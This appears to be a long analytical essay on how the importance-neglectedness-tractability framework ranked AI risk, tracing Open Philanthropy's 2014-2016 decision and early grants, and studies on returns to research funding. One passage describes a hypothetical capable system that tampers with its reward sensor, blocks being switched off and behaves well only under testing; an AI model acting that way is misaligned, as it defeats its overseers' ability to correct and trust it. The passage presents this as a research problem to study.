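Defining pandemic prevention narrowly would hardly reduce the scale of the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and only 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. By these estimates, nearly all the existential risk from pandemics comes from engineered ones, which the fewest specialists work on. AI risk scored four points higher than pandemics on neglectedness partly because AI safety work was defined more narrowly than pandemic prevention.

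One fair reply is that disease surveillance protects people from both natural and engineered viruses, so it would be misleading to say that only ten people are reducing the risk. It is less clear that ordinary AI research helps to control a superintelligence. But this reply depends on how useful the indirect work is, and 80,000 Hours would need evidence of that in both fields. Anyone who counts disease surveillance because it might help should also count research on reliable AI, with a discount for how little of it is relevant.

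### Leaving out future effort

The usual score describes a problem as it is today. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for problems that will receive much more effort later, though it suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

This was a serious omission for AI risk because spending was growing fast. Farquhar's totals roughly doubled in both 2015 and 2016, and *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later 80,000 Hours profile, puts spending in 2020 at around $50 million.

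Suppose that, in 2017, the deadline for solving the problem was 20 years away. If spending stayed at $10 million a year, the field would spend another $200 million before the deadline. If spending instead doubled every year for five years and then stayed at $320 million, it would spend about $5.4 billion. That is 27 times as much, which would lower AI risk's neglectedness score by nearly three points, from 8 to about 5.

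This calculation treats a dollar in 2017 as equal to one in 2037, but an early dollar could be worth less or more than a later one. Open Philanthropy worried that early work might prove redundant, because other people would do the most important research once the dangers were closer and easier to understand. If so, even 5 points would be too many. Wiblin argued that solving the problem might require a series of insights that build on one another. An early dollar could then be worth many later ones, especially if it also helped build a community that attracted more money.

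If Wiblin's argument is right, early work partly causes the field's rapid growth, so that growth is not just a reason to discount the work. But the argument is about what the money can achieve, so it belongs in the solvability score. Treating the field as though it would stay small is not a good way to account for the argument.

### How much spending would be enough?

Sadoff objects to the comparison with AI spending because the cost of making good policy varies too much for another field to be a benchmark. The same objection applies to the comparisons with luxury goods and dung beetles. People spend far more on building houses than on smoke alarms, but that doesn't show that houses need more smoke alarms.

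Comparing safety spending with spending on AI progress is legitimate for one purpose, judging how urgent the problem is. Wiblin argued that growing investment in AI had made it more urgent. If more money brings powerful AI sooner, safety researchers have less time and may need to expand faster to finish their work. But this doesn't show what the ratio between the two kinds of spending should be.

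Looking for useful work that nobody is paying for is more informative. In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged that there was little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open technical questions. He also believed that some existing organisations could use substantially more money. When the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for Musk's programme, about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. This response makes it hard to argue that $10 million a year had already paid for everything worth trying, although researchers will apply for money when someone offers it and many of the proposals may have been weak.

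There is also an economic reason to expect governments to spend too little on existential risks. A country that reduces such a risk pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations. 80,000 Hours points out that the United States has only about 5% of the world's population, so its citizens would receive only about 5% of the benefit to people alive today. This argument applies to existential risks in general, and it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

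Sadoff adds that hypothetical catastrophes can only have "hypothetical price tags". The ITN framework can produce such a price tag, though a very uncertain one. With the 2017 scores and logarithmic returns, AI risk would stay ahead of global health until spending reached about $30 billion a year. If doubling the effort would remove only 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, that threshold would fall to about $300 million.

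## Why did Open Philanthropy make AI risk a priority in 2016?

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 because Karnofsky, its executive director, had come to think that very powerful AI might arrive within 20 years and that researchers could already do something useful about the dangers. His staff judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but didn't give the causes numerical scores. They used the criteria to decide what to find out about AI risk. The answers depended largely on judgement, and Karnofsky's friends and colleagues supplied much of the evidence.

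### Third place in 2014

In early 2014, Open Philanthropy began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, a brief look at whether the cause deserved more research. Its staff already knew the main arguments and wanted to find out why so few computer scientists had responded to them. One of the people they interviewed was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversation (2014), there had been little serious discussion of the risks among AI researchers.

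In June, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger applied the three criteria to global catastrophic risks in general. He rated these risks as highly important, and as uncrowded because governments and insurers tend to ignore unlikely disasters and future generations can't hold anyone to account. He rated them poorly on tractability because people have little experience of such disasters and, as Karnofsky had noted in 2012, success is hard to recognise. He tentatively concluded that the two strengths outweighed the weakness.

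Berger was more worried about dangers that people create than about natural ones. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been about 4% (0.9³⁰). Our long survival therefore suggests that the natural risk is low, but it isn't evidence about the risk from technologies that are only decades old or don't exist yet. His three leading candidates, in order, were biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks), geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming) and AI.

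He had little confidence in AI's place on the list. Most academic AI researchers didn't regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he hadn't seen credible researchers publish a rigorous assessment to support their lack of concern, and he thought funding one could be valuable even if it proved them right.

Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a fairly low chance of making a difference. They worked for the same organisation, used the same criteria and had access to the same investigation, so their disagreement shows how much the criteria left to judgement when nobody had put numbers on them.

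### The conference and the question of crowding

Open Philanthropy paused the investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the same subject for January 2015. It hoped the conference would clarify the state of the arguments. Staff member Howie Lempel and scientific adviser Jacob Steinhardt attended on its behalf.

After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk announced his $10 million gift. In an update a few weeks later, Open Philanthropy called the conference a major reason to revise its views. It now considered AI risk highly important, but no longer knew how crowded the field was. AI therefore stayed in the second tier of its priorities:

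| Risk | June 2014 | Early 2015 | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | First | Top priority | Large government budgets but little money from foundations; enough to do for a full-time specialist |
| Geoengineering | Second | Second tier | Only about $10 million a year of identifiable funding, and few researchers to support |
| AI | Third | Second tier | Unclear what Musk's gift would leave for others to fund |
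| Geomagnetic storms | Not a leading candidate | Second tier | Conflicting claims about how much damage a severe storm could do to power grids |

Open Philanthropy thought biosecurity was the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI. Biosecurity came first partly because it was a better fit for a full-time specialist, a practical consideration that the three factors don't directly measure.

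Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued in its August 2015 write-up of the AI investigation that the risks were uncertain but plausible enough to prepare for. It also gave several reasons why they might never materialise. For example, narrow AI systems that only analyse scientific papers could change the world before anyone built a system with general abilities. Progress beyond the human level might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

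Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the people who signed the open letter were worried about losing control of AI. According to Coefficient Giving, their worry would be a reason to take the problem more seriously, but if they weren't worried, their willingness to sign suggested that they hadn't thought about the question much, which was also a reason for concern. This makes some sense, because experts who haven't considered a danger can't reassure anyone about it. But the reasoning is risky, because worry and indifference among experts both support the same conclusion.

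The staff checked how crowded the field was by examining the research proposals that the Future of Life Institute had received. *Future of Life Institute grant*, from GiveWell, explains that the institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in its first round. Open Philanthropy saw a strong case for adding to this and recommended about $1.2 million. In *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, Karnofsky (2015) admitted that his staff had spent too much time on the decision and should have made more progress on hiring a biosecurity specialist. By then, interest in AI risk was growing quickly. He raised the priority of the cause and hired a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to survey who was doing what.

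### At least a 10% chance within 20 years

Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He wrote that the cause had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability".

The claim about importance rested on transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a system wouldn't need every human ability, and doing the work of scientists in one important field might be enough. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

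He placed little weight on surveys of experts. In the one he considered most useful, the median answer implied a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2024, but he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. Recent progress in AI impressed him more. In a standard test of image recognition, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Researchers had achieved much of this with deep learning, a general method that also worked for speech and the board game Go.

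The estimate depended most on long discussions with Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, three early-career AI researchers whom Karnofsky described as close friends. Together with three other researchers, they were listing the kinds of human reasoning that AI systems couldn't yet reproduce. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined opinions suggested a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample and that outsiders couldn't check this part of his reasoning.

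He thought that transformative AI would do more good than harm. He worried most about misuse, for example by an authoritarian government, and about accidents in which a system pursued a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But the stakes were so much higher than in his other causes that, in his view, they more than made up for a 90% chance that the problem wouldn't arise within 20 years.

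### Few groups and few large funders

Karnofsky found only a few organisations that focused on the risks, and most of them had links to effective altruism. Their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, who had few professional reasons to study the subject. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder working on AI risk on a similar scale.

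To judge neglectedness, 80,000 Hours counted existing resources, while Karnofsky looked for valuable work that nobody was doing, such as research by policy experts on how governments should respond to transformative AI. His method gives a funder more useful information, but it makes neglectedness harder to separate from tractability, because a gap is worth filling only if somebody could do useful work in it.

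He accepted that this part of his case left "plenty of room for doubt". Several rich AI companies had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and they might end up doing everything he planned to fund.

### What changed his mind on tractability

Tractability had been Karnofsky's "biggest reservation". Transformative AI could easily be more than a century away, and he had given a lot of weight to the argument that researchers would be using completely different methods by then, so work on today's systems would be irrelevant.

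His new view of timelines weakened that argument. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, its developers would be more likely to build on methods that researchers could already study. Someone can accept this and still think early work would be useless in most futures. Suppose a tenth of all AI risk comes from systems built in the next 20 years, and doubling today's research would remove 5% of that tenth and none of the rest. Doubling would then remove 0.5% of the total risk, half of what 80,000 Hours estimated.

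Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that there were specific technical problems to work on. Coefficient Giving gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn the most reward. A program that plays Atari games learns to play well because its reward is its score. A much more capable system in the real world might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might behave well in every test because it had no opportunity to do this until people put it to use. Researchers could start looking for ways to avoid the problem before such a system existed.

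Karnofsky also thought that grants could help even if the research they paid for came to nothing, because they would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks. Open Philanthropy already used this slow approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy. It is a reasonable strategy for a patient funder, but a larger field only helps if its members eventually find something that works. Failure is hard to recognise because a field can grow for years without reducing the danger.

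He saw "real questions" about whether there was much worth doing yet, but also a reasonable amount of potential. He thought this was enough given the importance and neglectedness of the cause, which meant it needed to be only modestly tractable.

### Staff time and the reservations

Karnofsky called the decision a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was making on any other cause that year, but he was mainly committing senior staff time. He wasn't sure he would find any very large grants to make. He planned to review the decision after about a year.

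The usual formula leaves out how much staff time a cause requires. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but too few people to spend it well, so it normally preferred causes with grants that were ready to make. Few organisations worked on AI risk, which made the cause neglected but also left few organisations to fund. The staff would have to find researchers, learn the subject and perhaps help start new groups. A cause like this can offer an excellent return per dollar but a much lower one per hour of a grantmaker's time. Karnofsky decided that AI risk was promising enough to justify the extra work.

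He also listed reasons why the decision might be a mistake:

- Publicity about the risks could encourage exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation, and turn AI researchers against the subject.
- Catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent.
- Planning for a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile.
- He and his staff might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing their views.

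Open Philanthropy tried to guard against the echo chamber by asking 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk, and it made a particular effort to find critics. By the time of the post, it had spoken to 25 of them. Most seemed generally supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. However, most had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent researchers whom he thought might be very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are some evidence that people in the field didn't find his views absurd, but only weak evidence that he was right.

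### Did the criteria drive the decision?

Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that he had long seen AI risk as important and neglected. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he published that September, describes his earlier doubts. He first heard the arguments in 2007 from people connected with MIRI. He found them fascinating and thought the issue deserved more attention, but he doubted that he should act on them. He assumed that relevant experts would be worried if the danger were real. Since they weren't, he thought they probably had good counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish.

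In a long 2012 critique of MIRI, he suggested what one of those counterarguments might be. Future AI systems might be "tools" that answer questions rather than "agents" that act to achieve goals, and a tool would have no reason to resist human control.

Karnofsky began to change his mind after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of appearing unserious, but didn't seem to have definite reasons for dismissing them. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could escape human control. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Russell agreed with its central concern, the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and no AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools. After the conference in January 2015, he concluded that the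 experts he had been deferring to didn't exist, because no academic field had the relevant expertise.

Karnofsky at first took experts' lack of interest in AI risk as a sign that the risk wasn't real. Once he decided that they had never studied the question, the same lack of interest made the cause look neglected. The ITN framework gives no way to choose between these interpretations.

There is good evidence that the criteria still influenced the decision. By early 2015, Karnofsky believed the danger was real, but he worried that whatever had persuaded him had also persuaded other donors, and that the cause was no longer promising. He didn't make AI risk a major priority until his staff had examined the proposals to the Future of Life Institute and Dewey had surveyed the field. If they had found that Musk's money covered everything useful, he might well have stopped there. The staff were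 also willing to turn down some unusual causes. They investigated atomically precise manufacturing, a speculative technology for building objects atom by atom, and decided not to prioritise its risks.

The evidence that the criteria put an existing judgement into words is at least as strong. In June 2014, before the investigation was finished, Karnofsky said that he hoped to make AI risk a priority if his guess about the experts was right. The criteria had no agreed weights and no minimum score, so weakness on one criterion did not have to rule a cause out. For example, Karnofsky usually preferred causes with grants that were ready to make, but he set that preference aside when he found few for AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that his change from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. He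 saw nothing wrong with this, because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders a lot of influence over its choices.

His standard of evidence had changed as well. He used to distrust projects whose staff couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science persuaded him that people had sometimes achieved a great deal through reasoning alone. He cited examples such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery long before most people agreed. This change made him more willing to accept AI risk as tractable, but it came from his reading and experience rather than the framework.

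Social ties are a third possible explanation. Nick Beckstead investigated catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy on contract while still at the Future of Humanity Institute. He then joined Open Philanthropy's staff and shared a house with Karnofsky. Dewey had worked at the same institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Karnofsky, had previously run MIRI. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

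He had known people in this community since 2007 and remained sceptical of their views on AI for years, so friendship alone can't explain the timing. The response to *Superintelligence* was also partly independent evidence, because it came from people outside his circle. But his friends had much more influence on the estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he said he wouldn't have given the cause such a high priority if there weren't a real chance of this. Someone with different friends in AI research might have heard a lower estimate.

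The ties also weaken one of Karnofsky's arguments for trusting the community. He observed that the three criteria had led Open Philanthropy to most of the causes that effective altruists were excited about, including farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risk. He therefore gave their enthusiasm more weight from then on. But Grace's warning about agreement within the movement applies here too, since members of the community had helped develop the criteria and some had investigated the causes.

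Most likely, new beliefs about experts, timelines and technical research drove the decision, while the framework determined which of those beliefs mattered. Because of the framework, Karnofsky asked whether anyone else was funding the work and whether the work could succeed, and he delayed a full commitment while he looked for answers. The framework didn't provide those answers, so someone who shared Berger's doubts about tractability in 2014 could have used the same three criteria and ranked AI risk below biosecurity.

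### The first large grants

The first big grant after the decision went to Russell. In August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch it at Berkeley under his leadership. The grant closely matched the argument in Karnofsky's post. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of AI research and help more people enter the field. It also knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon, and Russell wouldn't have announced a centre without more money. The staff predicted a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

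Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, which it found so hard to evaluate that it organised a special review of five papers and results. The grant was the largest MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016). In October 2017, Open Philanthropy announced another $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That is $1.25 million a year, about as much as MIRI had raised from all its donors in 2014.

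The largest of these grants went to OpenAI, which needed money much less because its backers had already pledged $1 billion. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $30 million over three years. The $10 million a year was roughly what Farquhar expected the whole AI safety field to spend in 2017. Neglectedness can't explain the choice of recipient. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and the grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who planned to visit about once a week. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on safety.

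OpenAI did become one of the world's leading AI companies, though this doesn't show that the board seat made its work safer. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued at the time that OpenAI was probably not working on the problems most relevant to superintelligence. He thought that, if so, its prominence would draw attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

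Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were now researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose opinions had shaped the 20-year forecast. Karnofsky may have been right about both the forecast and the grant, but outsiders had no independent way to check his judgement of the people he relied on for both.

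## Does extra effort do more good on a neglected problem?

An extra dollar usually does more good on a neglected problem if people have begun to make progress and if others have stayed away for reasons unrelated to how useful the work would be. It may do less good if the field has to reach a certain size before anyone benefits, or if others have looked at the problem and concluded that it isn't real or can't be solved. Both concerns applied to AI safety research in 2017.

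### Work that pays off only at the end

The case for neglected problems assumes diminishing returns, which Feng illustrates in an EA Forum essay with a curve of impact against resources that flattens as it rises. Some problems don't follow this curve, such as building a bridge, which carries no traffic when it is half built. The discussion of *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another EA Forum essay, gives the example of a political campaign, where winning more votes changes nothing before the campaign reaches a majority or after it has one.

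Suppose a vaccine will take exactly 1,000 years of work. Nobody is healthier after the first 999, and all 1,000 are needed, so it makes little sense to say that the early years do more good than the late ones. Researchers may do the easy parts first, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because the vaccine needs the hard parts too. Controlling a superintelligence could be like this if a system with almost the right goals would still cause a catastrophe.

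In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra effort does more good on a neglected problem when the problem's difficulty is uncertain by several factors of ten, because an early dollar is then more likely than a late one to complete the work. finm (2022) likewise notes in *Concave and convex altruism* that a sharp threshold looks smoother to someone who isn't sure where it is.

But when the range of uncertainty is narrower, extra effort can do more good on a less neglected problem. Suppose a campaign to pass a law is equally likely to need any amount up to $100 million. The first million has a 1% chance of being enough. If the campaign has spent $90 million without success, only $10 million of the range is left, and the next million has a 10% chance. The campaign is now far less neglected, but it is ten times as good a use of money. Neglectedness is therefore a better guide to research of unknown difficulty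 than to campaigns whose cost people can roughly estimate.

*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) discusses the end of footbinding in China. The practice lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A family that stopped on its own damaged its daughter's chances of marriage, so the first families to stop were worse off, and almost all the benefit came when enough others had joined them. Judged by its results so far, the effort would have looked like a failure until shortly before it succeeded.

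Côté and Steuwer were criticising charity recommendations, such as GiveWell's, that rely on past results, but their point applies to anyone who asks only what the next dollar will do. They compare two farmers moving a rock that is too heavy for one. The first farmer to arrive achieves nothing alone and the second seems to achieve everything, although the job needs both. A fairer method averages each farmer's contribution over both orders of arrival, which gives each of them half the credit. Economists call the result the Shapley value. Using it requires knowing how many farmers the rock needs, and Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can know the equivalent number for a social norm before the norm collapses.

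### Can a cause be too neglected?

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into the welfare of baitfish, of fish bred to stock lakes and rivers, and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these issues. Šimčikas first saw this as an advantage but later saw it as a disadvantage too, because starting from nothing is expensive. There is no earlier research to build on, all the staff are beginners with nobody to teach them, and supporters have to be persuaded to care about something they have never heard of. By contrast, someone who wanted to expand suicide hotlines could fund an existing organisation and hire people who already know how to run a hotline.

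finm compares such causes to a gold deposit deep underground. The miners first dig through rock and find nothing, then reach the gold that is easy to extract, and finally have to work harder for what remains. A graph of total gold against effort is S-shaped. It starts almost flat, becomes steep and then flattens again.

A simple formula has this shape. Suppose that spending r million dollars solves the following share of a problem:

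> p(r) = r² / (r² + 400)

| Spent so far | Share solved so far | Solved by the next $1 million | Solved by doubling total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0.25% | – |
| $1 million | 0.25% | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| $9 million | 16.8% | 3.2% | 27.9% |
| $20 million | 50% | 2.4% | 30% |
| $100 million | 96.2% | 0.07% | 2.9% |

The tenth million solves 3.2% of the problem, about 13 times as much as the first. Returns start to diminish at about $11.5 million, and by $100 million an extra million achieves less than the first one did. An extra million therefore does more good on the more neglected of two such problems if they have received $20 million and $100 million, but less good if they have received $1 million and $9 million.

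The ITN framework still gives the right answer if its user knows what doubling the current level of spending would achieve. But borrowing that figure from a more developed field can cause large errors. Someone who saw that a doubling solved 30% of a problem at $20 million, and assumed the same for a similar problem at $1 million, would overestimate the value of the next million by a factor of about 40. The formula gives no answer for a problem that nobody works on, because doubling zero spending adds nothing.

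The value of entering a neglected field also depends on how much money someone can contribute. In this example, a donor with $1 million solves 0.25% of an untouched problem. A funder with $20 million solves half of it, which is ten times as much per dollar. If the funder instead gave $2 million to each of ten such problems, it would solve only about 1% of each. finm concludes that increasing returns are a reason to concentrate money on a few projects and to coordinate with other donors, whereas diminishing returns are a reason to spread it out. Increasing returns can even make gambling sensible. A donor with $5 million would solve 5.9% of the problem by spending it directly, but would solve 10% on average by first betting it all on a fair double-or-nothing coin toss, because $10 million solves 20%.

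But early money is still useful if enough other donors follow. If others will spend $10 million on the problem anyway, one more million raises the total to $11 million and solves an extra 3.2% of the problem, even if it is spent first.

80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase when a field is very small, but it is unsure, because early work also reveals whether a problem is worth pursuing. Šimčikas agrees that this information can outweigh the cost of starting, and calls the case against very neglected causes "only a minor argument". Returns also can't increase forever, since nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. For example, a program that saves lives for $100 each couldn't use a trillion dollars, because that would mean saving 10 billion people, more than are alive.

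These replies show that returns must diminish eventually, but not that they already do in the smallest fields. In a competitive market, there is a reason to expect that firms have reached diminishing returns, because a firm with increasing returns can expand, cut prices and take customers from rivals until its returns stop increasing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities and research fields can't rely on this process. A small institute may be unable to prove that it would do much better at twice the size, and many donors wouldn't respond even if it could.

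### Was AI safety research still too small?

By 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, each additional person may achieve more than the last. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety in 2017. AI safety scored 8 points for neglectedness because so few people worked on it, but that was also a reason to wonder whether one more researcher would achieve much.

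A reader of Šimčikas's article thought that AI safety was still on the flat early part of the curve in 2020. The reader argued that nobody was building anything that resembled dangerous AI, so research papers could only inform more research papers. On this view, isolated early work contributes little, and most of the progress comes once a full field has real systems to study.

Studies of science give this view some support. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) reports that small groups of researchers often lack the critical mass for their interactions to transform a subject. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) followed nine fields, including nanotechnology and sustainability science, over several decades. As the number of authors grew, each author collaborated with more of the others, and the pattern was similar across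 fields. A field of 50 people in a few separate groups may therefore work differently from one of 5,000, but more co-authorship doesn't prove that each researcher discovers more.

AI safety had some advantages over a cause like baitfish. Its researchers could use the methods, conferences and university departments of ordinary computer science, and people who moved from mainstream AI research already had most of the necessary skills. Persuading them to move was the expensive part, so Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research that might fail, as long as it drew more able people into the field.

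It also means that isolated work and a full field were not really alternatives. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at a small institute, and the book's main effect on Karnofsky was to show him how weak the published objections were. It didn't make any AI system safer, so if it was valuable, that was largely because it led other people to take up the problem. Early work of this kind can have very high returns, but only if the field later grows large enough to make technical progress.

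If returns were increasing, the estimate that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk would be compatible with a much larger reduction from a later doubling. In the S-shaped example, a doubling solves 0.74% of the problem at $1 million and 30% at $10 million. In such a case, a single donor would have little reason to give a small sum, but a large funder would have good reason to try to build the field, provided that the curve does become steep. Nobody in 2017 could show that it would, because a field where research is ineffective also starts out flat.

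### How steeply do returns fall?

Even when returns diminish, they may do so slowly. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, warns that return curves differ in scale and shape between problems, so the amount already spent doesn't determine what the next dollar will achieve.

Economists often describe the steepness with a single number, η (eta). An extra dollar is then worth an amount proportional to

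> 1 / R^η

where R is the resources already going to the problem. If η is 0, every dollar does the same good. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt argued they should roughly be for a whole field. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024), Open Philanthropy used a value of 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to GiveWell's spending.

The table shows how many times more good an extra dollar would do on the more neglected of two otherwise identical problems:

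| Returns | Other problem has 10 times the resources | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (η = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell (η = 0.375) | 2.4 | 5.6 | 13 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Nuclear security received about 100 times as much well-directed money as AI risk in 2017, which gave AI risk a four-point lead on neglectedness. With GiveWell's figure of 0.375 for η, the same gap would be worth only 1.5 points. That figure may not suit a research field, since GiveWell can keep finding new countries and programmes to fund. But *Diminishing returns* (2023), an EA Forum reference page, cites Michael Dickens's 2016 argument that work on existential risk had no detectable diminishing returns, in which case AI risk gained no advantage from being a small field.

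The comparison with global health is better supported, because 80,000 Hours had separate estimates of what extra effort would achieve in each field. So the comparison doesn't depend on the shape of either field's returns curve or on a general rule that neglected problems offer better returns.

The rule matters when people know so little about tractability that they give every problem a similar score. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observes that 80,000 Hours' published solvability scores varied little, so neglectedness had a large effect on its ranking of problems. The essay recommends starting instead by expecting neglected problems to be less solvable. Global health and AI risk fit that pattern, since AI risk is more neglected and scored about 4 for solvability, compared with about 8 for global health.

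Even a brief investigation of a cause should count for more than how much money the cause already gets. Karnofsky liked to ask about crowding first because a few conversations could settle it. But someone already talking to experts can also ask what they would do with another million dollars, and the answer is directly relevant to a donor's decision. A long list of good unfunded projects in a crowded field is better evidence that extra money would do good than a small budget in an empty field is. So it is a mistake to dismiss climate change just because governments spend heavily on it.

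Crowded causes may even have advantages over neglected ones. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that effective altruists should do more to support mainstream social movements, because extra help can speed up large changes already under way. The example of the campaign that had spent $90 million fits this argument. The argument is less convincing for a movement that will succeed anyway, because an extra supporter might bring victory forward by only a few hours.

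### What have studies of research funding found?

80,000 Hours supports its view with the work of the four economists who found that steady progress in several fields takes more and more effort. The discussion of *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* contains a good objection, that the finding depends on how we measure progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors. Each researcher's yearly output has therefore fallen if we count doublings, but risen about 58,000-fold if we count transistors. We can't infer from either measure how much risk an extra safety researcher would remove.

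Other studies compare laboratories with different amounts of money or staff. *Research groups* (2015) reports that, in most analyses, the number of papers per member either is unrelated to group size or falls as the group grows. It also describes an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which found that laboratories with more NIH money published more papers, in more frequently cited journals, up to about $750,000 a year. Above that amount, both the number of papers and the journals' citation rates declined.

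*Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) compared the grants of individual Canadian researchers with four measures of their scientific impact between 2003 and 2007. Researchers with larger grants had more impact, but grant size accounted for at most 28% of the variation in impact. The data showed signs of a threshold at $16,000–25,000 a year, below which extra money made no difference, but were too weak to confirm it. Such a threshold would make the curve start flat, as in the S-shaped example, but the curve would describe one researcher's budget rather than a whole field.

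Two internal NIH studies measured how many more publications and citations each additional dollar brought. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (2018) uses them to argue for distributing grants more evenly. Many funders have instead made their grants larger. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (2022) reports that the average grant in China's largest programme of this kind rose from 180,000 yuan in 2001 to 720,000 yuan in 2020, and mentions economies of scale as a reason to expect larger grants to be more productive. Some science does need large sums, because equipment such as a particle accelerator is of little use if only part of it can be built.

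Most of this evidence points to diminishing returns within laboratories. It probably overstates what the extra money achieves, because funders give larger grants to researchers who were already more productive. But choosing a cause depends on the returns across a whole field, and a field might still benefit from having more laboratories even if each one has diminishing returns.

*Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that in physics, mathematics and economics, the number of papers per author rose very slightly as the number of authors grew. The effect was much weaker than in cities, where doubling the population goes with about 2.4 times as many new patents. 80,000 Hours expects almost the reverse, with increasing returns inside organisations and diminishing returns across fields. If every paper were equally useful, an extra researcher would contribute about as much to a crowded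 field as to a neglected one.

Papers are probably not equally useful, however. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* summarises Chu and Evans's analysis of 90 million papers. As a field grows very large, it becomes harder for new papers to get attention and for anyone to challenge established ideas, so progress doesn't keep pace with the volume of research. This is the best evidence here for preferring less crowded fields, but it concerns fields with many thousands of papers, and AI safety was much smaller than that in 2017. The studies give good reason to doubt the value of one more researcher in an enormous field, but little evidence about whether the hundredth researcher in a new field achieves more or less than the tenth.

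### Do other people know something?

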